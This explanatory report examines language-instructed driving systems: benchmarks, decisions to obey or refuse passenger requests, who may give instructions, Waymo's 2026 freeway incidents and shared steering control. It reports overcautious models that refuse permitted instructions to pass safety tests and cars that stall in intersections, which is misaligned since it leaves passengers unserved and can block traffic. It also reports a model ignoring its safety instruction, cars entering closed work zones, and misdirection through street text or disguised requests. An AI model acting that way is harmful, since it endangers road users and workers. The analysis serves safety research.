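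The team ran 849 scenes with and without instructions, and measured the average displacement error (ADE):

ADE = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> ‖*ŷ*<sub>t</sub> − *y*<sub>t</sub>‖, summed over *t* = 1, ..., *T*

Here *ŷ*<sub>t</sub> is the predicted position at step *t*, *y*<sub>t</sub> is the human driver's actual position, and *T* is the number of steps. If a path is off by 1, 2 and 3 meters at its three steps, its ADE is 2 meters. Many scenes had instructions from several annotators, so the team reported the best, average and worst result for each scene.

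| Mean ADE (meters) | No instruction | Best wording | Average wording | Worst wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 6,201.443 | 9.999 | 78.527 | 151.420 |
| Without the most extreme scenes | 2.879 | 2.732 | 2.929 | 3.11 |

The headline result is that instructions reduced the average error by 98.7%, from 6,201 meters to 79. But an average error of six kilometers on short city clips means that a few scenes had extremely large errors. When the team removed the roughly 20 worst scenes, the average without instructions fell to 2.879 meters, so those scenes must have been off by something like 250 kilometers each.

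These failures often happened when the car should have stayed still for a long time, and an instruction to wait for the light seems to have helped the model keep it still. This is useful, but a simple check that rejects physically impossible paths would catch the same failures.

With the extreme scenes removed, the average instruction did slightly worse than no instruction (2.929 meters against 2.879). The reported 5.1% gain comes from using the best wording for each scene, which the team could identify only after scoring every wording. A passenger speaks once and can't choose this way. Picking the best of several results would produce some gain even if the wording made no difference, because the model's output varies from run to run. A fairer comparison would run the planner without instructions just as many times and keep its best result too.

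Instructions of up to four words did worst, raising the error from 3.001 to 3.323 meters, while those of 9 to 12 words lowered it slightly, from 2.916 to 2.887. Instructions that mentioned nothing in the scene, such as "Go straight", also made the path worse, while those that mentioned a moving road user, such as "Follow the yellow car", made it a little better. This is a problem because real passengers often speak in short phrases. The annotators had already seen the drive, so longer instructions may have helped simply because they revealed more of the correct path.

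Some individual results were much better than the averages. In one scene, adding the instruction "Go straight when the stoplight turns green" stopped the planner from predicting a left turn into oncoming traffic. But ADE measures only how closely a path matches the one a human drove, so it can't show whether the model understood the request. The planner also needed about 20 minutes to process each clip.

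### Requests with several stages

The doScenes clips are short, so Roy and colleagues built doPlan to study instructions such as "stay behind the bus until the intersection, then move left". Nineteen licensed drivers watched stretches of recorded driving and wrote instructions in the same way. Instructions for the shortest fifth of the stretches, which lasted up to 45 seconds, averaged 9.8 words, and 29% had several steps. Those for the longest fifth averaged 27.8 words, and 63% had several steps.

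The researchers then gave four driving models the same sensor data with different text: no instruction, the correct instruction, an unrelated instruction from another drive, or a reversed instruction (for example, "left lane" instead of "right lane"). They measured the error over the next five seconds for 4,315 instructions.

| Instruction given (ADE in meters) | OpenEMMA | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2.0 |
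|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.342 | 2.663 | 1.979 | 1.451 |
| Correct | 3.307 | 2.784 | 2.100 | 1.834 |
| Unrelated | 3.359 | 2.846 | 2.106 | 1.816 |
| Reversed | 3.340 | 2.872 | 2.081 | 1.858 |

The correct instruction helped only OpenEMMA, and only by 1.1%. It increased Alpamayo 2.0's error by 26%, slightly more than an unrelated instruction did.

This doesn't necessarily mean the models ignored the passenger. Most of the requested maneuvers weren't due yet, and over five seconds a model that correctly waits looks the same as one that didn't understand the instruction. For the 2,161 instructions that the researchers could match to a maneuver in the recording, the maneuver began a median of 24.6 seconds after the start of the prediction, and only 9.8% began within five seconds. Nobody recorded when a passenger would have spoken, so the delay between instruction and maneuver is unknown.

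So the researchers looked separately at turns that were about to happen. Only about 27 of the 612 matched turns (4.4%) began within five seconds. For these, Alpamayo 2.0's path ended at least a meter toward the requested side 49.3% of the time with the instruction and 48.0% without it. With so few turns, that difference is negligible.

Giving navigation text more weight made Alpamayo 2.0 more responsive to it. The average distance between its paths for the original and reversed instructions grew from 0.22 to 0.68 meters across the range of weights. But a further check of 387 predictions at each weight found no case where it moved toward the requested side for both the original instruction and its reversal. Some of the reversals may have been impossible to carry out, for instance because there was no lane on that side.

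AutoVLA shifted its heading in the requested direction. The shift was largest when the turn was less than five seconds away, and was still about a quarter of that size when the turn was more than a minute away. Some early response is reasonable, since a driver may need to change lanes before a turn, but a car that starts to drift left a minute early may not be distinguishing a pending request from an active one.

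Longer, closed-loop tests give the models time to finish. You et al. asked six systems to visit places in a set order, to use a particular space if another was occupied, or to return to a place they had to remember. None of the 504 runs succeeded, though some of the failures may have had little to do with language. In one run, the car hit an object and then stayed blocked. The only long instructions any system completed were to maintain some behavior until an event occurred, and these succeeded in only seven runs.

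### Changing the words but not the scene

A car that carries out "turn left" may have been about to turn left anyway. You et al. therefore ran each scene twice from the same starting point, once for each of two feasible but incompatible instructions, such as turning left and going straight. They used 64 such pairs in the CARLA simulator, each with three wordings.

In 93.2% of the six main systems' successful runs, the car followed one instruction in a pair but failed when given the other. LMDrive completed 12% of individual instructions, more than any other main system, but never completed both instructions in a pair. No system completed a pair under all three wordings.

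These figures probably understate how much the instructions affected the driving, because success also required driving safely and completing the instructions fully. Under looser rules, a model called SimLingo satisfied both instructions in 36% of cases, compared with 1% under the strict rules. Because the looser rules give credit for getting close, the gap suggests that the car often headed the right way without completing the instructions.

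In *GridDriver*, Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) measured how far a change of wording moves the planned path. Their planner gives a small language model a navigation instruction and a top-down view of the surroundings built from camera images, then predicts where the car will go over the next three seconds. The team edited the text while keeping the recorded scenes fixed.

Reversing the requested direction of a turn shifted the path by 0.65 meters toward the new side, while requesting a turn where there was no junction shifted it by only 0.13 meters. The planner's view of the road seems to reduce its response to an impossible instruction without eliminating it. Both shifts are small compared with the width of a lane, so they show that the instruction influenced the path, but not that the car would have completed the turn.

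GridDriver can also describe the scene in a sentence before planning, and the team edited those sentences too. A false warning about a pedestrian shortened the planned path by 0.49 meters, about as much as a true one (0.46 meters). The sentence "Road ahead is free" lengthened the path by 0.64 meters when the road was free and by 0.55 meters when it was blocked.

This is more worrying than the small response to impossible turns. The edited sentences were the model's own explanations, not passengers' speech, but a passenger who wrongly says "it's clear, go" might have a similar effect. GridDriver's instructions came from templates such as "Take a left at the T-junction", so its response to natural speech could be quite different. The team ran the planner in a research vehicle, but the planner didn't steer it.

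### Act, ask, show or carry on

When a request is unclear, the car can act on the likeliest reading, ask, show what it intends to do, or keep driving as before. (Whether it should carry out a request that it does understand is a separate decision.)

Suppose a driverless taxi is traveling at 10 meters per second and there are two gray cars beyond the crossing. The gap behind the nearer car is 70 meters ahead of the taxi, and the gap behind the other is 120 meters ahead. The taxi needs 25 meters to stop comfortably, at 2 meters per second squared, so it has 4.5 seconds before it must begin to brake for the nearer gap.

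Acting on the most likely reading has no downside if that reading is correct. If the taxi chooses the nearer gap and the passenger meant the other one, it might need 20 seconds to pull out again and drive there. OpenEMMA always acts, producing a path even when an instruction makes no sense. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that this can make it look more capable than it is.

Asking "the first gray car or the second?" and hearing the answer might take six seconds. At a steady speed, the taxi would cover 60 meters in that time. It would then have to brake hard, at 5 meters per second squared, to stop at the nearer gap. If it slowed gently to 5 meters per second while asking, it would cover only 42.5 meters and could still stop comfortably at either gap. Slowing down would add about three seconds to the trip, whichever car the passenger meant.

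Counting only time, asking is therefore worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess is above 15% (3 ÷ 20). If a wrong guess meant missing a freeway exit and losing ten minutes, that threshold would fall to 0.5%.

Robots already ask questions like this. The robot in *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) stops moving when an instruction is ambiguous and continues after the person answers. The system in *Take That for Me* (2025) asks only if it can't identify the object the person means by other means. A robot can often stay in place while it waits for an answer, but a car in traffic has to keep driving safely during the conversation.

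The taxi in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* confirms every request with the question "You want me to [action], is this correct?" In a test of 33 requests, its language model classified 32 correctly, so nearly all the confirmations would have been unnecessary. It misclassified the other, a request to stop, as "drive more carefully".

Confirmation would let the passenger catch that error, but waiting is most dangerous when the request is to stop. At 10 meters per second, the taxi travels another 40 meters during a four-second exchange. It would be better for the taxi to begin slowing gently as soon as a request might mean "stop", and to confirm while slowing. But it shouldn't brake hard at every unclear word, because unnecessary braking increases the risk of a rear-end collision, as Greer and colleagues point out.

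Showing the intention on a screen takes less time, because the person needs to respond only if it is wrong. Winter and colleagues display the planned path over the view from the front camera. This wouldn't be enough for the gray car, because a three-second plan reaches only 30 meters ahead at this speed. The screen would show the taxi going straight on whether or not it had interpreted the request correctly. A marker at the chosen gap would be much more informative.

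The display also has to be sparse. Winter and colleagues found that frequent text and too many icons overwhelmed the passenger. The text may be wrong, too. In a sample of frames from the nuScenes dataset, the model's explanations were fully correct 80% of the time.

A passenger in a driverless taxi can study the screen, but a supervising driver who looks at it for two seconds at 36 km/h travels 20 meters without watching the road. So when a driver is supervising, the car should usually either act on a likely interpretation of a low-risk request and let the driver correct it, or ask a short question aloud. The driver can ignore the question if the traffic is demanding.

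Carrying on as before takes none of the passenger's attention. It is the right response while an instruction is pending, and a reasonable one if the transcription makes no sense. But the passenger can't tell whether the taxi is waiting to pass the crossing or didn't register the request, and may repeat it or start to worry. A brief "after the crossing, okay" would solve this. If the taxi has misinterpreted the request and drives past both gaps, it may have to go around the block.

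The scene can also change after the passenger agrees to a plan. Greer and colleagues suggest treating instructions as soft constraints that the car rechecks as the scene changes. If the gray car pulls away before the taxi arrives, the taxi can still stop at the marked gap, because the passenger has confirmed the spot.

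## Deciding whether to obey, wait or refuse

After interpreting a person's request, the car must decide whether to carry it out. It has to judge separately whether the request is acceptable at all and whether it is safe at that moment. A request to run a red light is unacceptable even if the junction is empty. A request to move to the left lane is ordinary, but following it would cause a crash if another car were alongside. A few seconds later, the same move might be safe.

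The car can usually judge a request's acceptability once, from its wording, and should refuse and drop any request that fails. Safety depends on the traffic, so if a maneuver is unsafe now, the car has to wait and keep checking. Software that confuses the two judgments might keep a passenger waiting for a maneuver it will never make, or permanently reject one it could have made three seconds later. Judging acceptability sometimes also requires knowing where the car is. For example, turning right on red is legal in most of the United States, but in New York City it is illegal unless a sign allows it.

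In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the two judgments separately in the CARLA simulator. For 150 routes, they wrote instructions that were dangerous only because of what was happening on the road, such as an order to stay in lane and hold a set speed just as an obstacle blocked the way. Another 15 routes had instructions that would be dangerous anywhere. The team also ran 210 routes with no traffic and every light green, where the car should do whatever the person asks, so that a car could not appear safe by ignoring every instruction.

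### Four questions about every command

*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) describes Jev-AD, the clearest worked example of the two judgments. Its core is Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that chooses among predefined answers instead of writing text. Jev gives a probability for each answer and takes about 0.13 seconds.

When a passenger speaks, Jev answers four questions about the command:

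1. Does it explicitly ask the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law?
2. Is it unrelated to driving?
3. How aggressively does it ask the car to drive, on a scale from 0 ("stop") to 4 ("as fast as possible")?
4. Which maneuver does it request: none, a stop, a lane change to the left or right, or letting a merging vehicle in?

The answers to the first two determine what happens to the command.

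| Jev's estimate | What the car does | Typical command |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "unsafe" is 0.8 or more | Refuses | "Ram into the car next to us" |
| Probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.2 but below 0.8 | Holds the command until the passenger clarifies it | "Stay glued to the bumper of the car ahead so nobody cuts in" |
| Probability of "unrelated" is 0.5 or more | Ignores it | A remark about the weather |
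| Anything else | Carries it out when it is safe | "I'm late for a meeting, please get me there quickly" |

The low threshold for holding a command makes sense because a needless question does little harm. The simulator has nobody to ask, so there the car doesn't carry out held commands. If the car refuses or holds a command, the software that chooses maneuvers never receives its text. If the car accepts it, that software receives the passenger's words along with a standard version, such as "assertive: drive somewhat faster than traffic". On ten test scenes, leaving out the standard version and passing on only the passenger's words cut the share of commands that had the intended effect from 90% to 65%.

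In a small test, Qu and colleagues tried the four questions on 138 commands in English and Chinese. Jev blocked all 23 unsafe commands, counting both refusals and holds, and none of the 105 safe ones. Llama-3-8B, an older open model, let three of the 23 through. OpenAI's GPT-6-luna blocked all 23 but also blocked 4.1% of safe commands, and its answers to identical calls differed for 8.7% of commands. On ten borderline requests that have no correct answer, 37% of GPT-6-luna's answers were refusals, while Jev refused none and held three.

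The first question covers only what a command explicitly requests. "Turn left now" requests nothing illegal, so it passes even if someone is crossing the side street. The second judgment is meant to catch that danger.

### Looking two seconds ahead

Every half second, Jev-AD chooses one of up to five actions: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. For each available action, a small language model predicts how the car and up to eight nearby vehicles will move over the next two seconds if the car performs that action for half a second and then holds its lane and speed. Qu and colleagues call this second model a language world model because it uses a text description of the traffic to make its predictions.

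Conventional code then turns the predicted movements into short phrases, so Jev never has to do arithmetic with coordinates. The code works out whether and when the car would collide, the shortest time to collision with the vehicle ahead or behind, and the car's final lane and speed. If the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, the code labels the action "DANGER". Jev reads these phrases along with the passenger's request. Its instructions are to avoid any action labeled as a collision or a danger if a safe one exists, and to pick the safe action that best fits the request.

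In one test, Qu and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from Interstate 80 in California. The passenger asks to move to the left lane while another car is approaching in that lane at 18 meters per second. When Jev has only a text description of nearby vehicles, it turns left at once and collides 0.95 seconds later. When it also has the predictions, the phrase attached to "left" is "COLLISION within 1.5 s", so Jev stays in its lane. It decides again every half second, using new predictions, and the car moves left after three decisions, or 1.5 seconds.

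A request stays active until Jev estimates at least a 0.5 probability that the car has completed it, so the passenger gets what they asked for slightly late without having to ask twice. Qu and colleagues describe no time limit for waiting, which hardly matters in simulated episodes of at most ten seconds. On a real road, a passenger who wanted to get past a truck may no longer care after two minutes, and an unexpected lane change then would be alarming. A real car would need to let old requests expire or ask the passenger again.

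### Fewer collisions, but sometimes slower stops

The main test puts two automated cars, one on a highway and one on a ramp, among five simulated vehicles where the roads merge. The team ran 50 scenes with five commands each, which gives 500 runs counting each car separately. They repeated the test with one automated car in 500 episodes of traffic recorded on two congested California freeways. They tested Jev without predictions, with predictions from the world model, and with predictions from two other sources. One is the assumption that every other vehicle keeps its present speed and heading. The other is a copy of the simulator, run ahead to see how surrounding drivers will react. This is impossible in a real car, but it shows how much better prediction could help.

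| Predictions that Jev receives | Collisions, simulated merging | Collisions, replayed traffic | Time to stop on request, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a description of the scene | 26.0% | 48.2% | – |
| Constant speed | 2.8% | 1.8% | 3.4 s |
| World model | 2.4% | 2.8% | 1.8 s |
| Copy of the simulator | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.5 s |

Predictions greatly reduced the number of collisions, but the way Jev-AD produced them made almost no difference. The constant-speed assumption, which needs no machine learning, did slightly worse than the world model in one setting and slightly better in the other, and both gaps are small enough to be chance. Most of the safety gain came from giving the model the likely result of each action instead of leaving it to work that out.

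The world model was useful when passengers asked the car to stop, because it had learned that the driver behind would brake too. The code assumes that the car behind will keep its speed, so it would label slowing down as a danger. Suppose both cars are traveling at 10 meters per second, 7 meters apart, and the first car brakes at 5 meters per second squared for half a second, slowing to 7.5 meters per second. If the second car kept its speed, the gap would shrink to about 2.6 meters within two seconds, and the cars would be about one second from touching.

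This false alarm repeats for as long as the other car stays close, whereas a random one would do little harm because the car decides again half a second later. On a simulated roundabout, the constant-speed assumption led the car to label slowing down as dangerous in 87% of decisions after a stop request, and the car took 8.3 seconds to stop instead of 2.2. In the merging test, it stopped in only 90 of 100 cases, compared with all 100 when it used the world model.

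Qu and colleagues also checked whether the driving matched the request. They tested each of 24 commands in 20 scenes and compared every run with the same scene without a command. To count as a success, a request to go faster or slower had to change the average speed by at least 2 meters per second, for example, and "Don't drive too fast" could not make the car speed up. Jev-AD did what the command intended in 93% of trials. In most of the failures, the car sped up too little when asked to go faster or nearly stopped when asked to slow down. In a separate test, it completed 85% of the 52 feasible lane changes.

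These results come from a simulator, where driving is much easier than on a real street. The simulator gave Jev-AD the exact position and speed of every vehicle, so it never missed a cyclist or misjudged a distance. The scenes contain only merges, roundabouts and freeways. Nobody has tested Jev-AD in a vehicle, and the only hostile commands it received were openly unsafe. Its world model also gives a single forecast with no measure of uncertainty, so it can't flag a scene unlike anything in its training data.

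### Telling the model, or taking the option away

Jev can disobey its instruction to avoid dangerous actions. In the merging test, when a safe action existed, Jev followed the instruction in 98.7% of decisions. At two decisions a second, it would disobey about once every 38 seconds in similar traffic.

The alternative is a hard filter, conventional code that removes dangerous actions from the list before the model chooses. The model can't override it, no matter how the passenger words a request.

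Relying on instructions looks even worse when the model drives directly. SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, accepts a tag that tells it to prioritize either instructions or safety. On the 150 routes with instructions that didn't suit the scene, Xie and colleagues counted 66 collisions with neither tag. Telling the model to prioritize instructions raised that to 166, while the share of harmless instructions it carried out on empty roads rose only from 52% to 56%. Telling it to prioritize safety cut collisions only to 60, and traffic violations didn't fall at all. The "unless it is unsafe" rule in OpenEMMA's prompt also depends on the model following this kind of instruction.

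In older driving software, a rule-based planner checked each navigation command against the traffic lights and pedestrians before the car acted on it. Xie and colleagues point out that single-network designs removed this step and left the network to learn the same judgment from examples. Their own model restores part of it. Before it outputs a path, it must output one of three labels: "strict" to carry out the instruction now, "cautious" to follow it while yielding to hazards, or "fallback" to override it. The team trained the model on an expert's driving, labeling every moment with one of the three. On those 150 routes, the model had 38 collisions and 9 traffic violations, compared with 60 and 61 for SimLingo with the safety tag.

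The network predicts the label, which was correct in 90% of a sample of frames but only 77% for left turns. Xie and colleagues say the label gives no formal guarantee of safety. A filter written in conventional code could still check it and refuse to execute any path that has the wrong label or crosses an occupied lane.

A hard filter, which removes every dangerous action, would have changed only one of Jev-AD's 12 collisions in the merging test, because only one followed a choice that went against the instruction. Eight involved a car trapped near the end of the ramp, where the predictions had labeled every option dangerous for several decisions in a row. A filter would leave no options there, so it needs a rule for choosing the least harmful action. It would be better for the software to keep the car from getting trapped, but a two-second forecast is probably too short for that.

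A filter also prevents the model from correcting the forecast's mistakes. If code that assumed constant speeds had removed "slow down" from the list whenever it looked dangerous, the model could not have stopped the car on the roundabout. A sensible filter would be strict about accelerating or entering another lane and more lenient about braking, at least when the only predicted danger is a car behind that has time to react.

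A hard filter is still worth having, especially in a driverless car, where nobody can brake if the model ignores its instructions.

### When caution is the problem

A car can also fail by refusing too often. When Xie and colleagues trained their model with the three labels alone, traffic violations on the 150 routes fell from 47 to 10, but the model carried out only 60% of instructions on empty roads with green lights. The team thinks it held back because it couldn't foresee what following an instruction would lead to. When they added a prediction of what would happen if the car did exactly what the person asked, that share rose to 83%, with about as few collisions and violations as before. The predictions mainly reduced excessive caution here, whereas in Jev-AD they mainly prevented reckless driving.

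The model was still somewhat overcautious. When an instruction named a speed, the model missed it by 4.3 meters per second on average, while SimLingo missed by less than 2. Xie and colleagues attribute most of the increase in error to the labels.

Refusing is also the easiest way to pass a safety test. In a study by You and colleagues, six driving models each received six requests that conflicted with safety or the law. Two requests called for refusal, and the other four called for something more helpful, such as a safe fallback or a modified version of the request. For example, a car asked to park in an occupied bay could wait or find another, and a car asked to exceed the speed limit could drive at the limit. The models gave only three fully correct responses, all refusals, and failed all 24 trials that called for a fallback or an alternative. LMDrive stayed safe in five of its six cases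 but responded correctly in only two. The study included no harmless requests, so it can't show how often these models refuse without reason.

Stopping is also a poor default. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that during a 2025 power outage in San Francisco, driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of intersections. Each car may have correctly calculated that it couldn't proceed with confidence, but a car stopped in an intersection can block ambulances and cause a collision.

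The same problem affects requests to stop. Jev-AD's passengers said "Please pull over and stop the car", but the simulator has no shoulder, so the car stopped in its lane, and the test counted this as a success. Doing this on a real freeway could be very dangerous. A driverless car should slow down but halt only at the first suitable place, and tell the passenger where that will be. If the passenger has seen a child in the road, a few seconds' delay is too long, so the car should also check immediately for hazards it has missed.

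A wrong refusal is worse for a passenger in a driverless taxi than for a supervising driver. The driver can usually make the maneuver by hand, while the passenger can only repeat the request, call the company or wait.

### Who may give instructions

The discussion so far has assumed one speaker, but cars often carry families, and people outside the car may want to direct it too. In Jev-AD, a new command replaces the old one. This works with a single passenger, but with several, whoever spoke last would be in charge. A parent could ask the car to drive gently, and a seven-year-old could cancel that a moment later by saying "go faster".

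The car could try to recognize each voice, but it will sometimes get this wrong. These mistakes matter less if requests that lower the risk require less authority. Anyone in the car, including a child, should be able to ask it to slow down or find a place to stop. Requests to speed up, overtake or go somewhere else should come from the supervising driver or, in a taxi, the person who booked the ride. A child who shouts "stop" for fun would cause a delay, but that is better than having the car ignore a child who is choking.

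A possible order of precedence, from highest to lowest, is:

| Source | What it may decide | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision or injury | Any braking or steering that is needed | No speaker can switch it off |
| Police officers and others who lawfully direct traffic | Where traffic may go, even against a light or sign | The car still avoids hitting anyone |
| Traffic law, official signs and road closures | What is allowed when nobody is directing traffic | Gives way to an officer's directions |
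| Supervising driver, or a remote operator if the car is driverless | Maneuvers, and how to get past an obstacle | The car checks every spoken or remote suggestion against the traffic |
| Passenger who booked the ride | Destination, stops and driving style | No request that breaks a rule above |
| Other passengers, including children | Slowing down, stopping, comfort | No request that adds risk or changes the trip |

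This order applies to requests, not to physical control of the steering wheel. In a supervised car, the driver can see the officer and is responsible for obeying, so the software mainly needs to avoid interfering. A driverless car has to recognize the officer itself.

A remote operator ranks above the passenger because the operator is responsible for the vehicle and may know about a closure ahead. But the operator sees the street through cameras, perhaps with a delay, while the passenger may have seen a cyclist beside the door. A passenger's warning should therefore make the car slow down and check its surroundings again, even if the passenger has no authority to change the plan.

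Official signs are the only street text in the table. Words on a truck, a T-shirt or a piece of cardboard can be useful information ("road flooded"), but the car shouldn't treat them as instructions. A vision-language-action model needs particular care here because it processes the passenger's words and the camera images together, which someone could exploit to misdirect the car. People inside might also disguise a dangerous request as a harmless one. In the 15 routes with instructions that would be dangerous anywhere, SimLingo's driving score fell from 95.7 to 76.0, and that of Xie and colleagues' model fell from 94.7 to 83.9, so training helped but didn't solve the problem. The best general protection is to limit what any instruction can make the car do, whoever it comes from.

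Impostors are a problem for the second row too, and the car can again require more proof as the risk rises. Obeying a fake officer who says "stay back" wastes a minute. The car should have stronger evidence before it drives through a red light because someone in a yellow vest waved, such as a patrol car nearby or confirmation from a remote operator who has looked through the cameras.

### The patrol cars on Interstate 280

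On November 6, 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway while debris was cleared, a routine maneuver known as a traffic break. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitated. An officer swerved a cruiser into the gap, and the Waymo fell back in line.

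Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The ban had more to do with construction sites than with the patrol cars. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymos had driven into a closed work zone on November 5, and that the department cited repeated cases of this kind in finding an "imminent hazard". Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. To get the ban lifted, it must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

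The proposed order of precedence gives the right answer for the traffic break, since officers outrank the route and the car should therefore stay behind them. But the officers signaled by positioning their cars and gave no spoken instruction that a language model could have interpreted. Software that doesn't know what a traffic break is may treat a slow patrol car with a gap beside it like any other slow vehicle it can pass. Waymo hadn't answered questions about the incident when Police1 published its account, so it isn't clear whether the car failed to recognize the instruction or recognized it and ranked it too low. If the car failed to recognize it, it would need better perception, which an order of precedence can't provide.

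It was also unclear whether anyone was in the car. If a passenger had been inside and had said "go around them", Jev-AD might have allowed it. The request would pass both of its judgments, since the words don't explicitly ask the car to break a law and the forecast would show no collision if the gap stayed open for two seconds. Nothing in Jev-AD's description of the scene represents an officer's order, so a driverless car needs a further input that marks a stretch of road as closed by the police. The safest default is to treat the road as closed when patrol cars are holding back traffic, until they move off or a remote operator confirms that the car may pass, because wrongly stopping would only delay the passenger a little.

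The highway patrol and Waymo had no contact in this case, and contacting the company wouldn't have been fast enough anyway. Under rules California adopted for driverless vehicles in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (KTVU, *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*). A car traveling at 65 miles per hour covers about 870 meters in that time. After an official message, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of an emergency area (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). These rules suit a fire or a siege, where officers can close off several blocks, but on the freeway the car has to interpret the officers' instructions directly.

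Spoken orders from outside have failed too. In May, police chased a Waymo that had driven through a freeway construction zone with a couple inside, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In an interview relayed by Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*, one of the passengers recalled officers shouting "Stop Waymo" as the car drove on. If the car obeyed any shout of "stop", anyone on the sidewalk could halt it. A shout combined with a siren and flashing lights is much harder to fake and should be enough to make the car pull over.

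The construction cases show a weakness in the order of priorities in the table above. Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026, and its notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gives two possible causes: the cars failed to recognize the construction zone, or they entered it by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The table could lead to the second error because it ranks avoiding a collision above respecting a closure. A car that swerved around a slow truck into a coned-off lane would be following the table, but it might hit a road worker it hadn't yet seen.

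The top row therefore has to cover people the car can't see. The software should assume that a closed lane has workers in it and count the risk to them when it compares swerving with braking. In most cases it would then brake behind the truck.

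## Combining the driver's steering and braking with the planner's plan

A supervising driver can disagree with the car without speaking, by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal while the planner follows its own plan. The software then has two inputs for one vehicle. It can average them, let the driver and a motor push against each other through the steering wheel, intervene only when a crash is close, or follow one complete plan and discard the other. These methods matter only in cars with a supervising driver. Whether the driver can switch the automation off entirely is a separate question.

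### Averaging two safe plans into a crash

The simplest method is weighted blending:

*u* = *a*·*u*<sub>human</sub> + (1 − *a*)·*u*<sub>machine</sub>

Here *u* is the command the car receives, such as a steering angle or a sideways shift, and *a* is the driver's share of control, from 0 to 1. The designer can fix *a* or let it change from moment to moment. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, describes blending as the standard method in fields from powered wheelchairs to driver assistance. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), designers of shared control still often start with blending.

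Blending works well when the two inputs nearly agree. If the planner aims for the middle of the lane and the driver prefers to be 20 centimeters further left, equal weights put the car 10 centimeters left of the middle, which is harmless.

Suppose a crate 1.8 meters wide lies straight ahead of a car of the same width. The car has to shift at least 1.8 meters to either side to miss it. The driver swerves 2 meters left, while the planner's plan is to go 2 meters right, and either would be safe on its own. Counting left as negative, equal blending gives 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the car drives straight into the crate.

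Adjusting the weights hardly helps, because blending is safe here only when one side has almost all the control. The blended shift is 2 − 4*a* meters, which clears the crate only if *a* is at most 0.05 or at least 0.95.

Trautman traces the failure to the assumption that the driver and the planner each have only one possible path. His alternative keeps several possible paths for each and picks the most probable combination. In a simplified version, the planner might give the right-hand path a probability of 0.6 and the left-hand path 0.4, while the driver's steering indicates a 0.9 probability of going left. Going left scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and going right scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the car goes left. The full method also includes the likely movements of other road users and a term for how well the driver and the car agree.

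The same method handles a driver who looks up from a phone, panics and jerks the wheel toward oncoming traffic. The planner gives that path almost no probability, so the car ignores the input. Blending the driver's steering with the planner's would take the car partway into the other lane.

In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) proved that blending is a restricted special case of the probabilistic method, and that it is in general worse for safety, efficiency and agreement taken together. The 2016 paper illustrates this with thought experiments and concludes that blending can't be used for assistive driving. That seems too strong, since blending is fine for small corrections, and the probabilistic method is only as good as its probabilities, which a real car has to estimate. Blending should not be used, though, when the driver and the planner would pass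 an obstacle on opposite sides, because the average of their two paths could hit it.

### Pushing on the same wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor act on the same steering wheel, which combines their inputs. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020) describes each as holding the wheel with a certain impedance, which is roughly how stiffly each resists being moved from its target angle. Drivers raise their impedance by tensing their arm muscles, and software can raise the motor's.

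If we treat the driver and the motor as springs and ignore the road, the wheel settles at

*θ* = (*k*<sub>H</sub>*θ*<sub>H</sub> + *k*<sub>A</sub>*θ*<sub>A</sub>) / (*k*<sub>H</sub> + *k*<sub>A</sub>)

where *θ*<sub>H</sub> and *θ*<sub>A</sub> are the angles that the driver and the automation want, and *k*<sub>H</sub> and *k*<sub>A</sub> are their stiffnesses. This is weighted blending again, with *a* = *k*<sub>H</sub>/(*k*<sub>H</sub> + *k*<sub>A</sub>). Two equally stiff pushes in opposite directions would still steer at the crate. But the driver can feel the disagreement at once, and can change *a* by gripping harder or letting the wheel go.

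The driver's share of control therefore depends heavily on the motor's stiffness. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared a soft setting of 5.96 newton-meters per radian with a stiff one of 18.46. A driver whose arms had a stiffness of 10 would have 63% of the control against the soft motor and 35% against the stiff one.

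Some designers limit the steering motor's torque to guarantee that the driver can overpower it. In *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020), the motor could apply at most 5 newton-meters. On a wheel 38 centimeters across, a driver could match that by applying about 26 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a 2.7-kilogram bag.

Software can also adapt the motor's steering guidance to the driver. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) describes a simulator study in which 18 people made double lane changes, sometimes while distracted, as sensors measured their forearm muscle activity. Guidance that adapted to these readings lowered their workload and the risk of leaving the lane, compared with fixed guidance or none. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel. This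 helps when the guidance is right, but it gives the motor more control just when the driver is least likely to notice a mistake.

### Stepping in only to prevent a crash

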